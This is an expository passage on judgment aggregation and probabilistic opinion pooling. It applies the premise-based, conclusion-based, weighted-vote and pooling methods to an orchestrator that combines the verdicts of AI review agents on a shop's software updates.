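The distance-based rules of the previous section connect the two procedures. In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger give disagreement about the conclusion a weight t, relative to a weight of 1 for disagreement about each premise. At t = 0, choosing the nearest consistent set is the same as the premise-based procedure. As t grows, the rule approaches the conclusion-based procedure. At t = 1 it is the ordinary Hamming rule, which approves release if the votes for release plus the votes for p exceed the number of agents, and the votes for release plus the votes for q do too. In the shop example, the rule produced a tie because 2 + 1 equals the number of agents, 3, rather than exceeding it.

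Their model makes the same assumptions as Bovens and Rabinowicz's. In very large groups, a procedure reliably approves sound updates only if the agents' reliability exceeds a threshold. This threshold is 0.5 for the premise-based procedure, 0.618 for the Hamming rule and 0.707 for the conclusion-based procedure. In small groups of moderately reliable agents, the Hamming rule or the conclusion-based procedure can be better, especially when sound updates are uncommon. Above a reliability of about 0.75, the choice of procedure makes little difference.

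None of these rules is the best possible. Hartmann and colleagues show that if the agents derive their verdicts entirely from the premises, the number of votes for each premise contains everything relevant to the decision. A majority vote discards some of this information because it treats 3–0 and 2–1 alike. Suppose three agents each judge a premise correctly with probability 0.65, and all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely. A premise accepted 3–0 is then true with probability 0.86, and one accepted 2–1 with probability 0.65. The most accurate rule therefore approves only if majorities accept both premises and at least one of the votes is unanimous, since the probability that both premises are true is then at least 0.56 (0.86 × 0.65). This rule is right 78 per cent of the time, barely better than the simpler procedures.

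To use such a rule, the orchestrator must know how reliable the agents are and how often each premise is true. Hartmann and colleagues warn that an orchestrator that wrongly set reliability at 0.5 would ignore even a unanimous vote. In a 2009 revision of the paper, they conclude that it is better to assume advisers are highly competent than to underestimate them. It is often hopeless to estimate a jury's competence, but an orchestrator can estimate its agents' reliability by running them on old updates whose faults are known.

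### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

The premise-based procedure approves every update that the conclusion-based procedure approves, and some others, because if a majority accepts both premises, each premise must have a majority. It therefore produces fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful approvals, whatever it does to overall accuracy. With eleven agents at 0.65, it refuses 28 per cent of sound updates instead of 70 per cent, but approves 13 per cent of updates with one false premise instead of 2 per cent.

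Alabert and Farré compare the procedures by a weighted sum of these two error rates. For wrongful approvals, they use the rate when exactly one premise is false, which is the worst case. If both errors have equal weight, the premise-based procedure is better at every reliability above one half and for every odd number of agents from three up. The averages for three agents don't contradict this result, because they assumed that only one update in four was sound and so gave less weight to refusing sound updates.

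The conclusion-based procedure becomes the better one when wrongful approvals are sufficiently worse than wrongful refusals. With three agents of reliability 0.65, they must be more than about 1.9 times as bad. With eleven agents the threshold is about 4, and it rises to about 11 if their reliability is 0.75. An owner who worries mainly about leaking customers' data might therefore prefer the conclusion-based procedure while her agents are few or weak, and switch to the premise-based one as they improve. However, the conclusion-based procedure is a blunt way to be cautious because it is as strict about discount codes as about security holes.

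Alabert and Farré also propose an intermediate rule, which they call path-based. It approves an update if the agents that accept both premises outnumber those that reject p and those that reject q, each counted separately. With eleven agents that each judge a premise correctly with probability 0.65, it approves 42 per cent of sound updates and 3 per cent of those with one false premise. With three or five agents, it is identical to the conclusion-based procedure.

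More reliable agents reduce both errors at once. According to Alabert and Farré's figures, the premise-based procedure needs 41 agents with a reliability of 0.65 to approve 95 per cent of sound updates, but only nine with a reliability of 0.80.

### When the premises are linked

A rushed update is more likely both to miss what the owner asked for and to open a security hole. Such correlations change how often each combination of passes and failures occurs, but not how well the procedures handle each one. Suppose half of all updates are sound and the other half fail on both counts. With three agents, the premise-based procedure is then right 72 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based one 67 per cent, so their ranking reverses even with no additional agents.

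An agent's mistakes on the two premises may also be linked. Alabert and Farré's extreme case is a judge who decides that no contract existed and so must also decide that nobody broke it. In the shop, an agent that misunderstands the update may get both premises wrong. Suppose an agent is right about q 80 per cent of the time when it is right about p, but only 37 per cent of the time when it is wrong about p. Its overall reliability on q is still 0.65, but it now recognises a sound update 52 per cent of the time instead of 42. Because that is more than half, adding agents no longer pushes the conclusion-based procedure towards refusing everything. With three agents and the four combinations equally likely, the conclusion-based procedure is right in 83 per cent of cases and the premise-based one in 79. An orchestrator that assumes each agent's answers on p and q are independent could therefore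 choose the wrong procedure.

### When agents know something about the verdict itself

Both procedures assume that an agent's verdict contains no information beyond its answers on p and q. Suppose the general review agent finds that the shop had to withdraw the last four updates to the same file, for reasons nobody recorded. This is evidence against the release, but the agent can't tell whether it counts against p or q. It may judge that each premise is probably true and still doubt that both are. The premise-based procedure discards that doubt. If comparisons with past updates gave the right verdict 80 per cent of the time, that agent alone would do better than three agents using either procedure in the original example.

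But verdicts can also reflect considerations that should not count. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether the premise-based procedure gains an advantage when voters ignore the official criteria or add private ones, for example when a professor cares only about research. A review agent might oppose an update because of the code's style, and a bare "no" would look the same as a "no" based on the four withdrawn updates. The orchestrator can ask for the reason behind any verdict that doesn't follow from the agent's own answers, and treat that reason as separate evidence if it is relevant.

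### How the orchestrator splits the question

The result of the premise-based procedure also depends on which questions count as premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the procedure unstable for this reason. In their example, the conclusion is "(A or B) and (C or D)". Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, while other majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D". The group therefore rejects the conclusion if it votes on the four parts, but accepts it if it votes on the two "or" statements.

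The shop example can also produce the same problem in the opposite direction. Suppose the orchestrator splits q into three questions, whether the login page, the checkout and the order history are each free of serious holes, and each of three agents finds a hole in a different page. All three would reject q if asked about the update as a whole, but each page passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure gives the verdict that the update is secure. The conclusion-based procedure would block the release however the orchestrator divided the question, as long as the agents' answers to q stayed the same.

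An orchestrator that chooses how to split the question could steer the decision without misreporting any votes. It could also do so by accident if it splits the question differently each time. Fixing the split before any reports arrive prevents the orchestrator from choosing one for its result, though a fixed split can still be a bad one.

Splitting a question into smaller ones is worthwhile if the smaller ones are sufficiently easier to answer. When three agents judge q as a whole with a reliability of 0.65, the majority recognises a secure update 72 per cent of the time. If they judge three pages separately at the same reliability, with independent mistakes, a secure update passes on all three pages only 37 per cent of the time (0.718³). Reliability on each page must reach about 0.80 before splitting the question works as well for secure updates. At that level, splitting also catches a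 hole on a single page 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the single question. The orchestrator can test whether its agents reach that level by asking them both versions of the question about old updates.

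## Giving each specialist the last word on its own subject

Once the orchestrator has split the release decision into p and q, it can ask only the testing agent about p and only the security agent about q, accept their answers and derive the verdict. List calls this the *distributed premise-based procedure*. In general, a different group of specialists decides each premise by majority vote, and the verdict follows logically from those decisions. The procedure would have held back the shop's original update.

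List points out in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that the procedure gives up anonymity as well as systematicity. Its judgments are always consistent, but they depend on which agent is treated as the specialist on each subject. If the orchestrator had swapped the two roles, the security agent would have accepted p, the testing agent would have accepted q, and the update would have gone out. Nobody is likely to mix up those two agents, but some findings belong to two subjects. For example, a discount code that reveals another customer's email address is both a malfunction and a security hole.

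### Fewer judges, but better ones

An agent may judge a premise more reliably if it has nothing else to attend to, but specialising also leaves fewer agents to judge each premise, so a majority vote cancels out fewer mistakes. List gives an example with twenty people and two premises. If all twenty judge both premises with a reliability of 0.6, the majority is right about each premise with probability 0.7553. If ten people specialise in each premise and their reliability rises to 0.7, that probability rises to 0.8497. The chance of recognising a sound update, which requires being right about both premises, rises from 57 to 72 per cent. These figures count a tie as a failure. Breaking ties with a coin toss would raise the single-premise figures to about 0.81 and 0.90, so the specialists would still do better.

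List proves that there is always a break-even reliability above which the smaller group of specialists beats the full group of generalists. He calculates it for groups of about fifty, divided equally among the premises:

| Reliability without specialising | Break-even with two premises | With three premises | With four premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.5281 | 0.5343 | 0.5394 |
| 0.60 | 0.6393 | 0.6682 | 0.6915 |
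| 0.75 | 0.8315 | 0.8776 | 0.9098 |

List finds it surprising that such small improvements are enough. They are enough for weak judges, but the stronger judges in the bottom row need larger ones. With four premises, generalists who are wrong 25 per cent of the time would have to cut their error rate to 9 per cent before specialising helped.

Unlike a committee, an orchestrator can also start one copy of an agent to judge p and another to judge q, so that each premise still gets as many judges as before. However, the owner pays for the extra calls, and copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

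### Weighing specialists against generalists

The distributed procedure does not use the judgments of the general review agent, which judged both premises. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, work out how to combine judgments from agents that judge one premise and agents that judge both. In their example, a hiring committee has one day to read two papers by a candidate, who should get the job only if both are excellent. One professor spends the whole day on the first paper and finds it excellent. The other two professors read both papers that day and conclude that the first is not excellent. The committee must decide whether the one careful reading should outweigh the two hurried ones.

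The answer depends on how much accuracy the hurried readers lose. Let s be the probability that an agent judges a premise correctly when it judges only that one, and b the probability when it judges both, with s greater than b and b greater than one half. The two premises are independent, as are all mistakes, and each premise is as likely to be true as false. Terzopoulou and Endriss's rule takes a weighted majority vote on each premise and derives the verdict from the results. A vote has weight log(s/(1 − s)) if the agent judged one premise and log(b/(1 − b)) if it judged both. The careful professor therefore outvotes the other two if s/(1 − s) is greater than the square of b/(1 − b). If b is 0.6, s must be above 0.69 for this to happen, and a specialist with an s of 0.9 outvotes five generalists but not six.

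The proof begins with a single premise. A "yes" from a specialist is s/(1 − s) times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, and a "no" is that many times less likely. Because the agents' mistakes are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The weighted vote therefore picks the answer that makes the reports more likely. With even prior odds, this is also the answer more likely to be true, so no other rule can be right about the premise more often.

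The proof then shows that if the group is right about p with probability P and about q with probability Q, its verdict is correct with probability ½ + PQ/2, averaged over the four combinations of true and false premises. This grows with both P and Q, so a rule that does best on each premise should also do best on the verdict.

Terzopoulou and Endriss state this result for all aggregation rules, but the formula doesn't hold for all of them. It assumes that the group recognises true and false premises equally well, and that its mistakes about p are independent of its mistakes about q. A rule that looks at the votes on both premises together can break the second assumption and do better. For example, the previous section's rule that also required one unanimous vote slightly outperforms separate majority votes, which are equivalent to Terzopoulou and Endriss's rule for three equal generalists.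 Their rule is still the most accurate way to settle each premise, but for the verdict, the orchestrator should keep each premise's probability instead of rounding it to yes or no.

Terzopoulou and Endriss also ask how many agents should specialise, always assigning equal numbers to each premise. With two agents, each should take a different premise. With three, either all of them judge both premises or two of them judge a single premise each. The second option is better if s is greater than b²(3 − 2b), which is 0.648 when b is 0.6 and 0.896 when b is 0.8. Under that option the third agent has no influence, because a specialist outvotes it on each premise.

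In calculations for groups of five to fifteen agents across a range of reliabilities, the best assignment never had more than three agents judge both premises. This held even when judging both lowered an agent's reliability only slightly, for example from 0.9 to 0.82. The results assume that the orchestrator knows s and b, and that all agents of the same kind are equally reliable. The next section covers weights for agents whose reliability differs individually.

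### The paradox of expert rights

Suppose the owner's developer submits another update, and the orchestrator asks both the testing agent and the security agent to assess every aspect of it. The testing agent runs the update and finds that it works, but suspects that a new login form is insecure. The security agent checks the form and finds it safe, but suspects from reading the code that the discount codes will fail.

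| | p: does what she asked | q: no serious hole | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agent | Yes | No | No |
| Security agent | No | Yes | No |
| Each on its own subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both agents oppose the release, but if each has the last word on its own subject, the system accepts both p and q, so it must release the update.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of a climate committee. Half its members are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a critical threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. Each half accepts the claim in its own field and rejects the other half's claim. If each half decides the claim in its own field, the committee accepts both claims, which together imply that there will be global warming, a conclusion every member rejects. The title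 refers to a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen, who showed that letting individuals decide their own private matters can conflict with respecting preferences that everyone shares.

With two premises, the ordinary premise-based procedure never overrules a unanimous "no", because the majorities for the two premises always share an agent, and that agent accepts the release. With three premises it can, as in the case of the employees and the safety device. Nehring proves in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that any procedure that derives the decision from group judgments on the criteria will sometimes overrule a unanimous group, unless one member dictates the result or the decision depends on the criteria in a particularly simple way.

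Dietrich and List's theorem concerns expert rights. It says that if the agenda is *connected*, no aggregation rule that satisfies universality always gives consistent judgments while meeting two further conditions:

- *Minimal rights*: at least two agents each have the last word on at least one proposition and its negation.
- *Unanimity*: the system accepts every proposition that all the agents accept.

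An agenda is connected if every two propositions on it are *conditionally dependent*. This means that some set of other propositions on the agenda (possibly empty) is compatible with either of the two but not with both together. One or both of the two may be negated to meet this condition. The shop's agenda is connected because "do not release" is compatible with p and with q separately but not with both together, and "release" directly contradicts each of "not p" and "not q".

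The proof generalises the shop example. It uses two propositions on which different agents have the last word, and a set of further propositions that makes the two contradictory. Every agent accepts the whole set. The first agent also accepts the first proposition, the second agent accepts the second, and every other agent has the same judgments as one of them. The system must accept the two propositions because of the agents' rights, and the set because it is unanimous, so it contradicts itself. If the agenda isn't connected, it contains two propositions that no such set makes contradictory. A rule can then give one agent the last word on the first and another agent the last word on the second, accept whatever else is unanimous, and remain consistent.

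The theorem still holds if teams replace the specialists and each team has the last word only when all its members agree.

The same problem arises when the specialists report probabilities. *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* (Herzberg 2014) shows this for opinion pools, the formulas that combine several probabilities into one. Suppose the testing agent gives p a probability of 0.9 and q a probability of 0.1, the security agent does the reverse, and both give a probability of 0.09 that the release is right, meaning that p and q are both true. If the orchestrator adopts each specialist's figure for its own subject, p and q each have a probability of 0.9. The probability that both are true must then be at least 0.8, however p and q are related, although both agents put it at 0.09.

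The same conflict can arise over quantities. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend the premise-based approach to cases such as a country's GDP, which is the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. The group takes the median estimate of each basic quantity and calculates the rest from those medians. Suppose instead that the owner wants to forecast the profit from an update, and lets a sales agent estimate the number of extra orders and a finance agent estimate the profit per order. The sales agent expects 1,000 extra orders at £2 profit each, while the finance agent expects 400 at £5 each. Both forecast a profit of £2,000, but multiplying the sales agent's number of orders by the finance agent's profit per order gives £5,000.

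Fioravanti (2024), in *Expert Classification Aggregation*, finds a similar conflict when agents sort items into categories and every category must receive at least one item. Suppose two agents sort three faults into "fix now" and "fix later". The first agent has the last word on the first fault and would fix only the second fault now. The second agent has the last word on the second fault and would fix only the first fault now. If the orchestrator respects both agents' rights and their agreement about the third fault, all three faults go into "fix later" and "fix now" is empty. Fioravanti proves that no rule can always respect unanimity and the rights of two such experts, however many items and categories there are.

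### Avoiding the conflict

Dietrich and List describe three situations in which expert rights and unanimity are compatible. In one, the specialists' subjects are unconnected, so no proposition in one agent's field is conditionally dependent on a proposition in another's. They compare this to people living on separate islands and think it rarely happens in real decisions. The shop's owner can't arrange it while release is on the agenda, because the release rule connects p and q. If the orchestrator asked the agents only about p and q, they would give no verdict on release for the system to overrule, but this wouldn't change how safe the update is.

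Another possibility is *deference*, where an agent adopts each expert's judgments on that expert's own subject. Only one agent needs to defer. If the security agent adopts the testing agent's "yes" on p, it accepts both premises and the release, so the agents no longer unanimously oppose the release. The system can then adopt the security agent's whole report, which is consistent and respects both experts. Agents don't always defer when they should, so an orchestrator that relies on deference has to check that an agent has deferred.

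An agent can also be *agnostic*, making no judgment that could conflict with another expert's. The security agent would accept q but make no judgment on p, and so leave the release undecided. Again, one such agent is enough, provided the experts' rights can't directly contradict each other. An orchestrator can encourage this by instructing each specialist to answer only the question in its own field.

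Deference and agnosticism both deprive the owner of evidence. The security agent had some reason to think the discount codes would fail, and it might have been right. If it adopts the testing agent's answer or stays silent, the orchestrator can't weigh that reason. It is safer for each agent to record its own view of every premise first, even if another agent has the last word.

If none of these conditions holds, the system must give up either unanimity or some of the experts' rights. Dietrich and List mention rights that lapse when they conflict with a unanimous judgment. Under such a rule, the testing agent would normally have the last word on p, but the system would hold back any update that every agent opposed.

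### When to overrule unanimous specialists

In Sen's original problem, the choice between rights and unanimity is partly a question of values, because people have an interest in controlling their private lives. The shop's agents have the last word only because they are supposed to know more. Dietrich and List observe that when experts have rights over factual questions, the choice depends on which rule is better at finding the truth. They leave open which rule that is, saying it depends on how competent the experts and non-experts are and whether their judgments are independent.

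In the shop's case, suppose p and q are independent, each is as likely to be true as false, and all the agents' mistakes are independent. Each agent is right 90 per cent of the time on its own subject and 60 per cent of the time on the other's. The testing agent's "yes" multiplies the odds that p is true by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The security agent's "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The odds are then 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. The same holds for q, so the release is right with probability 0.857² = 0.73. The unanimous "no" is misleading because each agent opposes the release on the subject it knows less about.

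Now suppose the agents are right 70 per cent of the time on their own subjects and 65 per cent of the time on each other's. Each premise is then true with probability 0.557, and releasing the update is right with probability only 0.31, so the agents are probably correct this time in unanimously opposing it. The distributed procedure would still release the update, because each specialist accepts its own premise. A vote on each premise weighted by reliability would do the same. Both procedures treat a probability of 0.557 as a plain "yes", even though the two premises together only weakly support release.

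The release is more likely to be right than wrong if each premise has a probability above √0.5, or about 0.71. The reliability that this requires of a specialist on its own subject depends on how reliable the other agent is there:

| Reliability on the other agent's subject | Reliability needed on own subject |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 |

The probability that the release is right also depends on the shop's history. If each premise has held in 80 per cent of past updates, the prior odds for each are 4 to 1 instead of even. This raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.70 in the example with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.65, and the unanimous "no" becomes misleading again. But a probability of 0.70 or 0.73 may not be enough for an owner who fears a data leak much more than a delay.

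Overruling the specialists becomes harder to justify as the number of premises grows. Suppose there are three premises and three specialists, each of which accepts only the premise in its own field. If specialists have a reliability of 0.9 in their own field and 0.6 in the others, each premise has one strong "yes" and two weak "no" answers, and the release is right with probability 0.51. With four premises and four specialists, that probability falls to 0.28.

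These results depend on accurate estimates of reliability, and the disagreement itself may be a reason to doubt those estimates. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision maker whose experts agree on an option's expected value, although some are certain of one state of the world and others of a different one. Their disagreement about the state casts doubt on their reliability. The sales and finance agents, which both forecast £2,000, are a milder case.

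An orchestrator can test this doubt against its records. If the shop's two agents have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, they should disagree about any one premise 42 per cent of the time, and about both premises in about 18 per cent of updates. If they disagree about both in half of all updates, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the orchestrator shouldn't use the 0.73 figure to overrule them.

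### When specialists have evidence about the verdict

So far, each agent has opposed the release only because of its answers on p and q. Treating its verdict as further evidence would count those answers twice. This changes if the agents also have direct evidence about the release, like the withdrawn updates in the previous section.

Suppose a comparison with past updates gives the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the release is right, and that its mistakes are independent of the agents' other mistakes. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the reports on the premises gave odds of about 2.8 to 1 in favour of release. A comparison that counts against release multiplies these odds by 0.3/0.7, which lowers the probability that the release is right from 0.73 to 0.54. If both agents make independent comparisons and both comparisons count against release, the probability falls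 to 0.34, and the orchestrator should no longer overrule the agents. If both agents used the same list of withdrawn updates, the second comparison adds little, and the probability stays close to 0.54.

To find out whether an agent has such evidence, the orchestrator can ask the testing agent, for example, whether it would still oppose the release if the login form were safe. If the agent would then approve, its opposition depended entirely on q, which the security agent is better placed to judge. If it would still object, it has another reason, which the orchestrator should hear before overruling anyone.

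## Weighting specialists and combining their probabilities

The weighted vote in the previous section gave all specialists one weight and all generalists another. Agents usually differ more than that, and an orchestrator with a record of each agent's mistakes can weight each one separately. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for yes-or-no votes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the political scientist Bernard Grofman published the same result in 1984.

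### Log-odds weights

Suppose each agent judges a proposition correctly with its own probability r, whether the proposition is true or false, and all mistakes are independent. As with the two kinds of agent in the previous section, each vote then has a weight of ln(r/(1 − r)), the logarithm of the odds that the agent is right. These weights raise or lower the log-odds that the proposition is true:

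log-odds after the votes = log-odds beforehand + weights of the "yes" votes − weights of the "no" votes

If the proposition was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the first term is zero, and the orchestrator should accept the proposition whenever the "yes" votes have more total weight than the "no" votes.

| Reliability | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
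| Weight | 0 | 0.405 | 0.847 | 1.386 | 2.197 | 2.944 | 4.595 |

An agent with a reliability of 0.9 should outvote four agents at 0.6 (2.20 against 1.62) but not three agents at 0.7 (2.54). In the first group, the weighted vote always follows the strong agent and is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for an unweighted majority. In the second group, the weighted vote follows the strong agent unless all three others oppose it, and is right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for equal votes with ties broken by a coin toss.

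The four weak agents in the first group can't change the verdict, but they affect how sure of it the orchestrator should be. The strong agent is right with probability 0.98 if all four agree with it, but 0.64 if all four disagree, which may be too low for an owner who fears a data leak.

Weighting agents in proportion to their accuracy gives weak agents far too much influence relative to strong ones. Two agents with 60% accuracy, weighted 0.6 each, would outvote one with 90% accuracy, weighted 0.9.

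The shop's history is added to the sum like another vote. If 95 per cent of past updates opened no serious hole, q starts with log-odds of 2.94. A single "no" from an agent with a reliability of 0.9 doesn't overturn this, because q still has a probability of 0.68.

An agent needs separate weights for "yes" and "no" if it is better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose the security agent accepts 95 per cent of secure updates but also 40 per cent of insecure ones. Its "yes" adds ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87, to the log-odds of q, while its "no" subtracts ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48, so its "no" should count for almost three times as much.

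### Estimating the weights from past cases

Tests on old updates give only rough estimates of these weights. Suppose an agent judges 18 of 20 updates correctly. The best single estimate of its reliability is 0.9, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, so its weight could be anywhere from 0.84 to 3.5. Two agents with a reliability of 0.7 could outvote it at the lowest weight, while even eight agents with a reliability of 0.6 could not at the highest.

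A perfect score causes a worse problem, because a reliability of 1 has an infinite weight and no number of other agents could outvote it. An agent whose true reliability is 0.9 will still get all of 20 cases right about 12 per cent of the time. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. A score of 20 out of 20 then becomes 21 out of 22, with a weight of 3.04.

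Some weak agents also score well on short tests by luck. If four agents with a reliability of 0.6 each take a test of ten cases, the chance that at least one of them scores eight or more is 52 per cent. An orchestrator that used such a test to choose its expert would often pick the luckiest agent.

The shortage is worse for security, where serious holes may be rare. If only one update in 20 opens a serious hole, a record of 100 updates contains only about five cases for estimating how often an agent misses them. The owner's developer could add cases by planting known holes in copies of old updates, although these may be easier to find than real ones. If the orchestrator holds back every update the security agent objects to, and nobody investigates the objections, the record also won't show which objections were false alarms.

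Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator keep a probability distribution over each agent's skill at each kind of task and update it after every result, so that it continues learning while the system is in use. To choose an agent for a new task, it can draw a skill level for each agent at random from these distributions and call the agent with the highest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, mostly selects agents with good records but sometimes tries ones that have been tested little.

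### Scoring stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence is not a substitute for a track record, because it may not match the agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent says it is 95 per cent sure of its answers but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Weighting it by its stated confidence gives it a weight of 2.94 instead of the 0.85 it deserves, which is about three and a half times too much. Papamarkou and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can be systematically overconfident about their chances of success. They advise treating an agent's stated confidence as a noisy signal and calibrating it against results. In this example, the orchestrator would learn to treat the agent's "95 per cent" as 70 per cent.

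In 1991, Roger Cooke set out what is now the best-known method for testing the confidence of human experts. Experts first answer "seed" questions, to which the analyst knows the answers but they don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median, a lower value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and an upper value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the true answers should fall between the lower and upper values, split evenly around the median.

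Cooke's *calibration score* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain only five of ten true answers scores very low, since a well-calibrated expert would capture so few in only about two of every thousand tests. The *information score* rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by being vague. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

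*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* applies this kind of scoring to language models. One advantage is that an overconfident agent loses influence even if it knows a great deal. However, the seed questions must resemble the real ones, because an agent that is well calibrated about broken discount codes may still be overconfident about security.

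### Three ways to pool probabilities

Once the agents' probabilities are calibrated, the orchestrator needs an opinion pool to combine them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three kinds:

- A *linear pool* takes a weighted average of the probabilities.
- A *geometric pool* multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a single yes or no proposition, this amounts to averaging the log-odds. In both this pool and the linear one, the weights sum to one.
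- A *multiplicative pool* multiplies the probabilities without averaging, adjusts for what the agents believed before they saw any evidence, and rescales.

Suppose two agents each give q a probability of 0.8, and the prior probability of q is 0.5. The linear and geometric pools both give 0.8. The multiplicative pool multiplies the two agents' odds of 4 to 1, which gives combined odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94.

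The linear and geometric pools differ when one agent is nearly certain. If the security agent has a working attack and gives q a probability of 0.01, while the general review agent gives it 0.5, then with equal weights the linear pool gives 0.26 and the geometric pool 0.09. If one agent gives a proposition a probability of exactly zero, the geometric and multiplicative pools also give zero, unless another agent gives it a probability of one. In that case the pools are undefined, which is why Dietrich and List restrict them to agents that rule nothing out completely.

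#### What each pool preserves

The linear pool preserves agreement between the agents, and its result for a proposition depends only on their probabilities for that proposition. An orchestrator can therefore pool one proposition at a time, and the result won't change if other questions are added or removed. When there are more than two possible situations, as in the shop, only linear pools have both properties.

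But the weights must then be the same for every proposition. Dietrich and List observe that giving experts more weight within their own fields would be natural but can make the pooled probabilities incoherent. Suppose p falls in the testing agent's field and q in the security agent's. The testing agent gives p a probability of 0.9 and q a probability of 0.2, the security agent gives p 0.2 and q 0.9, and both treat p and q as independent. Each then gives "p and q" a probability of 0.18. If each agent has a weight of 0.8 in its own field and 0.2 in the other's, the pooled probabilities of p and q are both 0.76. To be coherent with these, the pooled probability of "p and q" must be at least 0.52, but any weighted average of the agents' probabilities for it is 0.18.

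The geometric pool is *externally Bayesian*. When all the agents receive the same new evidence, the result is the same whether the agents update before the orchestrator pools their probabilities or the orchestrator updates the pooled probability. Suppose two equally weighted agents assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to q, the proposition that the update is secure. A scanner then raises an alarm, which it does for 80 per cent of insecure updates and 20 per cent of secure ones. The geometric pool gives 0.43 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.37 if the orchestrator pools first and 0.45 if the agents update first.

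In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts heavily against linear pooling. They argue that new evidence should also change how much weight each agent gets, because an agent that gave the evidence a higher probability has a better record. In the scanner example, the first agent gave an alarm a probability of 0.26 and the second gave it 0.50. Changing their weights from one half each to 0.34 and 0.66, in proportion to those probabilities, makes the linear pool give 0.37 whether the orchestrator pools before or after updating. An orchestrator that uses linear pooling can therefore stay consistent by updating the weights along with the probabilities.

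The multiplicative pool has *individualwise Bayesianity*, which means that when only one agent has a piece of evidence, the pooled probabilities are the same whether that agent uses it before pooling or shares it with the group afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools have this property.

### Shared and separate evidence

According to Dietrich and List, the right pool depends on where the agents' probabilities came from. If both agents read the same code and reached 0.8, their agreement shows only that they interpret it the same way. That doesn't justify going above 0.8, so the geometric pool is appropriate. If one agent read the code and the other attacked the running shop, they have separate evidence that the update is secure. Together, this evidence is stronger than either part, so the multiplicative pool's 0.94 is right. Dietrich and List conclude that linear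 pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence.

The multiplicative pool can even contradict a view that all the agents share. Suppose 95 per cent of updates are secure, and two agents with separate evidence each give a particular update a 0.8 probability of being secure. Both think it is probably secure, but each must have found something suspicious to go below 0.95. Counting both findings lowers the probability to 0.46, whereas an orchestrator that averaged the reports would get 0.8.

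Specialists often share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose that reading the same code raised two agents' probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7, and each agent then ran a different test that raised its probability to 0.8. The orchestrator should count the shared reading once and the two tests separately. It can do this by using 0.7 as the starting point for the multiplicative pool, which gives 0.87, so it has to ask the agents for their probabilities both before and after their separate tests. Dietrich and List note that more complicated overlaps, such as evidence that only some of the agents share, need a more complicated pool.

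Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, argue that disagreement between specialist language models usually reflects different sources of information and should not be averaged away as noise. In one of their examples, an agent with old training data can't tell whether recent data confirmed a technology or found it harmful. Their model separates disagreement that further discussion could remove from disagreement caused by such gaps. An agent that still differs from the combined view after moving as close to it as its information allows needs a better tool or newer data. Kostka and Chudziak illustrate this only with constructed examples, and a designer must first specify which possibilities each agent can tell apart.

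### Pooling the premises or the verdict

The choice between combining reasons and combining verdicts remains when agents report probabilities. In the example above, one agent gave the two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the other gave them 0.2 and 0.9, and each gave the release a probability of 0.18. Averaging their verdicts gives 0.18. Averaging their probabilities for each premise gives 0.55, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.30.

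The other pools give different figures. The table assumes that the premises are independent and that each was as likely to be true as false beforehand.

| Pool | Each premise | Release, from pooled premises | Release, from pooled verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Geometric | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Multiplicative | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The same two reports can thus give the release a probability anywhere from 0.13 to 0.48. If the agents hold separate evidence and their probabilities are well calibrated, 0.48 is the right figure. Pooling the verdicts loses the fact that each agent has strong evidence for the premise the other doubts.

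A linear pool that covers p, q and the release together also makes p and q dependent, though neither agent believes that p has any bearing on q. It gives each premise 0.55 and the release 0.18, so if p turned out to be true, the probability of q would fall to 0.33. Elkin and Pettigrew regard this failure to preserve independence as more serious than the failure over updating. Dietrich and List are less troubled, since two propositions may be independent in everyone's opinion by accident. They think a pool needs to preserve independence only where it reflects how things cause one another. In the shop, whether the pool needs to preserve it would depend on whether the same rushed work tends to cause both kinds of fault.

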